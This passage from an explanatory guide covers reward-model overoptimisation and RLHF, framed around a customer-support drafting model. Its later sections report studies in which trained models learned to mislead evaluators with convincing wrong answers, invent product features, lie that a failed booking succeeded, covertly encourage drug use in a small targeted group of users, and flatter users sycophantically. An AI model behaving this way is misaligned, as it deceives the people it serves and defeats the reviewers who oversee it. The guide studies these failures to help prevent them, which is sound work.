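| Inspection | Staff can read each rule and check its source | Staff can read the whole prompt, but not the model's existing habits | Staff can only test the model's behaviour |
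| Reversal | Delete the rule and anything derived from it | Restore the old prompt | Restore the old weights, or retrain to remove a single bad correction |

A large set of records may still contain too few on a particular topic. The support desk could collect up to 1,600 corrected drafts a week, which is plenty for training, but perhaps only three a month about a particular bank. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) similarly reports enough edits to train on for English to German but too few for other language pairs. Such shortages are another reason to keep refund times in the help documents, where one correction is enough.

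Even with a lot of data, fine-tuning may do only slightly better than a good prompt. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using three small models to draft replies to patients. They scored each draft from 0 to 1 on how closely its content matched an expert's reply. The models averaged 0.10 without fine-tuning. Adding five similar past conversations to the prompt raised this to 0.13, and fine-tuning on 144,000 conversations raised it to 0.14. DPO, using preference pairs that AI agents had helped to create, also reached 0.14. All the scores are low, probably in part because clinicians answer the same message differently.

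The desk should therefore try a prompt that includes good past replies before it trains anything. Training makes more sense for a habit that appears in thousands of edits and persists despite clear instructions, such as promising a firm date when the documents give none. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, makes the change easier to undo because the desk can switch the adapter off. The desk should still keep the edits and the previous version, since it may not discover a bad correction until months after training on it.

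## Choosing how hard to optimise against a learned reward

The support desk can optimise lightly against its reward model, by showing the reviewer the higher-scoring of two drafts, or much harder, by picking the highest-scoring of a thousand or training the drafting model on the score for weeks. More optimisation nearly always raises the score, but beyond a certain point it also makes the replies worse, and the desk can't tell from the score when it has passed that point.

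### Why the top score is too high

Suppose that a draft's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The desk generates 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will average about 2.5, but the draft's quality will average only 1.25. The rest is error, because a draft can win by being good or by being overrated, and most winners are a bit of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which here becomes

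expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

With random error of this kind, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than with a perfect scorer, which would find drafts with an average quality of 1.77. Quality falls only if the errors grow as optimisation continues. A reward model learns from ordinary drafts, in which a longer apology might usually come with a more careful reply. Hard optimisation finds drafts with far longer apologies than any in the records, and the score keeps rising with length after the extra length has stopped helping anyone. Researchers call the slower improvement from random error regressional Goodhart and the failure on extreme drafts extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

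A reward model's errors about the best drafts do the most damage, because optimisation selects those drafts. In a theoretical comparison, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reversed a reward model's ranking either among the best answers or among the worst. When the ranking of the best answers was reversed, results could look acceptable after light optimisation and then collapse. Ranking the good answers correctly was enough for training to work. The desk should therefore spend much of its labelling time comparing good drafts with each other.

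### The gold-model experiment

Finding where quality starts to fall requires measuring it at every stage of optimisation, which takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better.

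The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They scored the results with the gold model, which they did not use in the optimisation.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model scored it at −0.34. Scores on single questions were erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

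Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. So upgrading the drafting model may not let the desk optimise any harder.

### Two curves and their peaks

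Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares a draft's probability under the optimised policy with its probability under the original one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the optimised policy's drafts.

For best-of-n, the desk can calculate it without running anything. Rank all the drafts the model might write by score, and let u be a draft's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of n makes a draft at position u more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of u averages −1/n over the chosen drafts, so

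KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of KL:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

α reflects how much the proxy helps, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit as d grows. Both depend on the proxy and the method, and the desk would have to estimate them. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

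Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β × d.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.35 as an example.

| Drafts per message (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
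| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.36 |

The gold reward peaks at about 20 drafts. By about 9,500 it is back to zero, so the desk would do just as well to send the first draft. The curve is fairly flat near the top, and 8 drafts give about the same result as 60. A desk that is unsure where its peak lies should choose the smaller number, which also costs less.

With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a d of 6.4, or a KL of about 41, compared with a KL of 2 for best-of-n. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same reward. Much of the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model is unrelated to the score, so a KL limit that works for best-of-n can't be used to decide when to stop reinforcement learning.

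### What the gold model leaves out

In the experiment, the gold model's score stands for both the reviewers' approval and the true quality of the replies, so its labels are correct by definition. The falling curve therefore shows the harm from a proxy that predicts those labels badly, but not the harm from labels that are wrong.

The gold model's scores are not always correct by a human standard. The best of 30,000 answers to the riddle was a long sentence about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

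Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, noting that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the desk had a reward model that predicted approval perfectly, approval would rise with every increase in n. But reviewers are more likely to pass a flawed draft if it sounds confident, so part of the rise could come from more convincing mistakes. True quality could peak much earlier than the gold curve suggests, and a chart of approval would not show this.

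### DPO without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different losses. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far each model could drift. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people.

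With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted further. When the researchers allowed a lot of drift, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model declined most, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

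This happens because the preference pairs don't determine how often the model writes replies outside them. Suppose one reviewer prefers draft A to draft B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is equally low whether the model writes each draft half the time or almost never writes either and instead produces a third reply that nobody has reviewed. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible replies, so the model has plenty of room to drift.

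The usual training statistics can't be used to find the peak, because neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply was closely related to its win rate. The desk should save several versions during DPO training and have people compare their replies, instead of assuming the last version is the best.

### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao's experiment, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model drifted from its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance.

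Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose one draft in a million scores above 1,000 by mistake, and one in a trillion scores above 1,000,000. A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 in either of these ways:

| Mistaken score | Original chance | New chance | KL |
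|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The second policy gets the same increase with almost no penalty, and 99,999 of its 100,000 replies are no better or worse than before. With even more extreme errors, the penalty shrinks towards zero. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

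Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. At the support desk the two are probably related, since a confident tone can raise a flawed draft's score more than a sound one's.

The two open reward models they examined appeared to be mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the best example they found would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 if used in 1% of replies, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the ordinary rise and fall in Gao's curves, though a future reward model could be heavy-tailed.

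One remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise a policy more than KL does for making any single reply many times more likely. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 4.6 for both policies, so the second no longer gets a smaller penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small language model on scores they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten. A higher proxy score often failed to bring a higher gold score under a KL penalty, but the two rose together more reliably under higher-order Rényi penalties.

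Best-of-n is less exposed to heavy tails because it can't make any draft more than n times as likely as before. A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail failure. If the desk rewards the predicted chance of approval, its reward is already bounded between 0 and 1. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen with a bounded reward. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses scores in this range and traces reward hacking to the drafts that score closest to the maximum.

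### How the remedies compare

Two studies compared several remedies, again with a gold model or GPT-4.1 Nano in place of people. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports the highest gold reward reached during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the final model's answers beat reference answers. The table shows their results for the smaller models.

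| Method | Peak gold reward (Wang and colleagues) | Summaries, Pythia 1B (Ono and colleagues) | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | General requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.27 | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble that penalises disagreement | 1.00 | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Avoiding unfamiliar replies (BSPO) | 0.96 | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
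| Planning for the worst reward (DRO) | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Planning for the worst regret (DRRO) | 1.43 | – | – | – |
| Discounting fragile scores (SignCert-PO) | – | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

The model did worse on general requests after ordinary reinforcement learning than with none. Stopping the training earlier would have prevented some of that harm.

An ensemble scores each draft with several reward models and lowers the score when they disagree. It did worse than ordinary training in three of the four columns. Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep its total size the same, which may have weakened it. BSPO helped with summaries for the two small models in the table, but with larger models it fell well behind ordinary training (63.1% against 89.9% for Qwen2.5 3B).

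DRO and DRRO are forms of robust optimisation, which considers a range of possible reward models close to the learned one. DRO maximises the reward under the worst of them, which is so conservative that the resulting policy can fail to favour the drafts the learned model ranks highest. DRRO minimises regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same possible reward model. It therefore spreads probability mainly across drafts with nearly equal scores. The policy's gold reward can still fall if DRRO training goes on too long.

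Each training step makes drafts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a draft to the other side of the average. If a small change would be enough, it gives the draft little weight or even counts it in the opposite direction. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had the least training data. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter model, it ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached at its peak, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. It still needed a KL penalty, and with a very weak one its results collapsed too.

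Each team's method did well in its own tests, and the models were far smaller than those most companies use. Both teams also used a gold evaluator to choose settings. The support desk has no such evaluator, so it would need expert-checked drafts to tune any of these methods.

### Which remedies can address reviewer error

Most of these remedies address errors in how the reward model predicts approval, not mistakes in the reviewers' own judgement. Ensembles, for example, can't detect a mistake that every member has learned from the same reviewers. If every member gives a high score to a confident promise of five days, there is no disagreement to penalise.

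Robust optimisation can do more if the desk sets its allowance for error correctly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy on the original policy's outputs. They then train the policy to do well under the worst of these. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

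true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²),

where χ² is another measure of drift. The guarantee assumes that the new policy never writes anything the original could not have written.

Suppose the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 2. If the reward model's scores have a correlation r of 0.8 with approval, the formula guarantees that approval will rise by at least 0.2. But if their correlation with fact-checked quality is only 0.5, true quality could fall by as much as 0.37. The formula holds regardless of why the proxy and the true reward differ, so it covers reviewers' mistakes as long as r is estimated from experts' checks.

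The desk can also refresh the reward model. It optimises a little, collects new reviews of the resulting drafts, trains a new reward model and repeats. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward, if α and β stay the same and the distances of the rounds add up to d. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the reward at a d of 6.4 from about 2.2 to 5.3. The real gain would probably be smaller, and it can't keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies such rounds, but its labels again come from a gold model.

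New labels from real reviewers correct the reward model only where the reviewers are right. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. If staff keep approving drafts with the wrong refund date, each new reward model will learn the mistake again from drafts that state it more persuasively.

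| Remedy | Reward-model error | Reviewer error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Helps if fresh reviews decide when to stop | Helps only if fact checks decide when to stop |
| KL or Rényi penalty | Limits how far the policy can exploit it | Limits the damage but can't identify mistakes |
| Ensemble | Helps where the models disagree | No help with mistakes that all the models learned |
| Bounded reward | Stops a few extreme scores from dominating | No help |
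| Robust optimisation | Helps if the allowance for error is about right | Helps only if the allowance comes from fact checks |
| Refreshed reward model | Helps with new kinds of draft | Helps only if the new labels come from fact checks |

### Setting the limit at the support desk

The desk can find a sensible limit for best-of-n with a small experiment. For each of 300 past messages, it generates 64 drafts and records which one the reward model scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Experts check the facts in the selected drafts without knowing how many drafts each was selected from. Staff also review the selected drafts in the usual way, but each reviewer sees only one draft per message.

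With 300 messages, the desk probably couldn't tell a quality of 0.71 from 0.67, but it would notice a large fall. It should choose the smallest n whose result is close to the best. For reinforcement learning or DPO, it can run the same comparison on versions saved during training. It needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the reward model or the drafting model, since either change can shift where quality peaks.

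The desk can also compare the two sets of judgements to find out what to fix. If approval and checked quality both fall as n rises, the reward model is failing to predict the reviewers' approval, and more data or a remedy from the 2026 studies may help. If approval keeps rising while checked quality falls, the reward model is predicting approval correctly, but the reviewers are missing mistakes. The desk then needs better labels and should lower n until it has them.

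## How systems learn to win approval without being right

When reviewers miss mistakes, training on their approval can teach a drafting model to make mistakes that are harder to catch, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a draft falsely promises five days. If the reviewer spots the mistake, the draft earns a low reward. If the reviewer misses it, the draft earns a high reward, and training makes similar drafts more likely.

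### Wrong answers that more people accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one small language model to answer reading questions and another to write programs. People then judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

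The rewards used in training only imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the tests supplied with each problem, out of an average of 34. Evaluators in a pilot had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

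| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

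Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

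As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect. On reading questions, though, the control model's arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". A support desk that rewarded only correctness might get accurate replies that staff don't trust.

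### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut most of the reading passages too short to contain the information needed to answer the questions. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was true for 86–88% of questions. The reward model received no passage at all. The drafting model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, but it could still learn to argue persuasively.

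Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

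The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the specialised reward model. In the programming task, the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. Wen's team argue in a reply included in the same post that many companies also cut long inputs and that busy people can't check long documents either.

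The critics agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt that ordinary training does so as strongly as Wen's figures suggest. Their objection is convincing for the reading task. The people in the study did accept more wrong answers, but the model could not see the passage, and a model that could might never have learned to write those answers.

A support desk can easily recreate the flaw. If the prompt leaves out the bank's refund times, the drafting model can learn which wording gets a date approved but not which date is right. T-Tech's rejections suggest that such gaps are common.

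### Confident claims about unknown facts

A model can also learn to make claims without evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants trained on the immediate satisfaction of simulated customers. The assistants could see a table of product features that the customers could not. When the table didn't show whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the assistants claimed it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

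The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model itself treated as true. Its claims had changed more than these estimates, so it seemed to have become less likely to report the truth rather than less able to recognise it. In the refund case, the assistant would promise five days to a customer whose bank isn't in the table. Staff can check such a promise, but the simulated customers had to rely on the assistant.

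### Misleading a small group of users

Users reward different things, and a model can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

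In therapy-style conversations, the researchers set up only 2% of users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by details in the users' backgrounds, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. It also targeted users whose backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

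Most of this harm would be hard to see in an average. If a chatbot misled every user in the 2% and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would have about a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones. The targeted model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

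- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the benchmark scores, which could give a company false confidence.
- **Filtering with an LLM judge.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, and none was best in every setting. Filtering often reduced the harm, and in the booking task it stopped the lies. But the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

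The judge detected open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering. The chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that the judge let through, even when the judge caught the worst ones.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. The study is good evidence that training can produce targeted behaviour, but not of how common this is in real products. The models were also small and are now old, though the main problem appeared in two model families.

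Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. The same is true of support staff if the desk keeps the reviewer's name and team out of the prompt. But the customer's message can still reveal which drafts are hard to check. If staff have no refund times for 2% of cases, a model could invent dates in those cases alone, and the overall approval rate would change by no more than two percentage points. The desk should therefore look at checked accuracy separately for each topic.

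### What OpenAI changed after GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case from a real product. The update combined a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

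None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers disliked the new tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. Restoring the previous version then took about a day.

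OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also said problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even if user trials went well.

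The episode shows that a trial based on approval can miss a serious fault. OpenAI published no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed, so it is unclear from this episode how dangerous such data are.

### How strongly people reward agreement

Later research suggests that people do prefer agreement, but not uniformly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to reuse the systems that gave them. *Who's in Charge?* found above-average thumbs-up rates for Claude conversations that could undermine users' independent judgement. These higher rates could reflect short-term satisfaction or a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

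Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Working at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they examined three sets of human preference data. For each set, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowdworker data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

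Much of this preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The result therefore depends partly on who judges and what the project asks them to do, both of which a company can control.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can amplify a small preference. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that every refund takes five days. The drafting model agrees in 20% of its drafts, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. As with edit costs, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β ideally multiplies each draft's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). The share of drafts that agree rises to 40% with β at 1, and to 65% with β at 0.5,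 which allows more drift. If the reward model instead scores correction one point higher, the share falls to 8% with β at 1. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model favours. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing drafts with very high scores can affect the result more than the average score does.

To test whether reward models more often favour agreement or correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several new replies then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

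They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, but did not test this. If they are right, support staff should be less biased than customers, because staff judge replies to someone else's message. This wouldn't help if the staff also believed that every refund takes five days.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a draft agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which the desk has for refund dates but not for most other topics.

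### Sycophancy in newer models

An LLM judge can push a model towards agreeing with users even if nobody mentions agreement in the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model with criteria that emphasised the value, and again with criteria that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite.

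The researchers chose values likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The gap was small but grew throughout training. A support team that asks a judge to reward empathy should state that a reply must still correct a customer's mistake.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 existing models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages designed to invite agreement. The share of replies that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the models. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from the most open users.

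Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7.0 points. Every model got worse, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles were artificial, but many support systems add customer details to the prompt in the same way. The desk should test its drafts with and without those details, especially on angry messages that contain a mistake.

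### How much applies to trained staff

None of these studies trained a model on approvals from experienced staff who had reference material. The table compares the people who gave feedback in each study with the desk's reviewers.

| Finding | Who judged | What differs at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong reading answers accepted | People with the passage but only three minutes | Staff know the policy, and often need to check only one fact |
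| More wrong programs accepted | Students who could run tests | Staff have more experience, but few replies can be tested by running them |
| Harm aimed at 2% of users | Simulated users | The model doesn't know the reviewer, but it can recognise the topic |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | People rating answers to their own messages | Staff judge replies to customers |

The programming result probably applies best. Those evaluators knew the subject and could check the work, but they tended to run a few simple tests that the trained model's programs could pass. Support staff who always check the customer's name and the refund amount could likewise miss a wrong date.

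Reference material helps only if staff have time to use it. Reading one of Wen's passages in full would take about 15 minutes, five times the limit. Looking up a refund date takes two minutes in the desk's example, but the reviewer in the sample record spent 48 seconds on the whole draft. Unless that reviewer already knew the bank's refund time, they would have missed the mistake even though the right information was available.

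New staff may need more protection. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared an assistant that echoed users' beliefs with one that corrected them, and warns that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving. The desk could give new staff drafts on topics they have already learned, or have a colleague check their approvals.

### Better-informed reviewers

Better information is the best supported of the proposed remedies. Wen's control model misled people much less when its reward reflected correctness, and Chandna's model became far more accurate when it and the reward model were given the full passage. Both results show that training improves when the feedback separates right answers from wrong ones, though neither came from giving human reviewers more information.

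The desk should give the refund table to the drafting model, the reward model and the reviewer. It should also give reviewers enough time to use the table, at least for the drafts whose approvals will go into training. For example, reviewers could spend the full two minutes checking the date in 500 drafts a week, which would take about 17 hours, compared with 333 for all 10,000. Those 500 approvals would be a safer basis for training than the other 9,500.

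### AI assistance for reviewers

Researchers have also tried using language models to help people judge difficult work, for instance by writing critiques or test cases. Wen and colleagues note that most evaluations of these methods did not include subtle, misleading errors, so it is uncertain how well the methods help people catch them.

Wen's team also tested a detector that looks for signs of incorrect programs in a model's internal activity. Similar detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on Wen's model. Companies should be wary of any tool tested only on deliberately planted faults.

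An assistant that shows reviewers evidence is probably safer than one that gives them a verdict. For example, a refund-date checker could display the bank's refund time beside the date in the draft, without relying on the draft's own links. The desk should also avoid training the assistant on whether reviewers liked its advice, because that would reward the assistant for being persuasive too.

### Judging after the outcome

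Another remedy is to ask for feedback only once people know what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant using feedback from a language model playing the customer. For one version, the model compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, it compared them after learning whether the chosen product had the required feature. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product they chose had the feature.

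| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, although one led to far worse decisions. The training used simulated outcomes, and the researchers argue that even imperfect simulations can help. An assistant's false claim can raise a customer's hopes without changing a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. However, the shopping task was unusually simple because the success of a purchase depended on one fact.

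Refund dates are almost as simple. Once the money arrives, the desk could compare the actual date with the promised one and correct the label on the original draft. It shouldn't treat the absence of a complaint as success, since a model could then learn to promise every customer thirty days. The score should fall whether the promised date is too early or too late.

The drawback of waiting is that the desk may have changed its drafting model by the time the result arrives. Many replies also have no measurable outcome. For these, the desk could show reviewers a likely outcome before they decide, such as "on day five, the refund has not arrived and the customer writes again". That prediction would have to come from the bank's refund table, because one based on the draft would repeat the draft's mistake.

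## Running the feedback loop continuously in production

The support desk could retrain its drafting model once a year, or it could collect reviews, train and release new versions continuously. A continuous loop can correct a recurring fault within days, but it can spread a flaw in the reward just as fast, because each version writes the drafts that train the next. Published examples include a round of training on users' reactions at Meta, which included a live test, and a coding model that Cursor can update several times a day.

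### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive, linked to long-term satisfaction and common enough to train on. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but the chatbot has so many users that this was still enough.

People's feedback on their first day was associated with whether they were still using the chatbot one to two weeks later, which served as a measure of long-term satisfaction. The odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, and 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up. A similar rise in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

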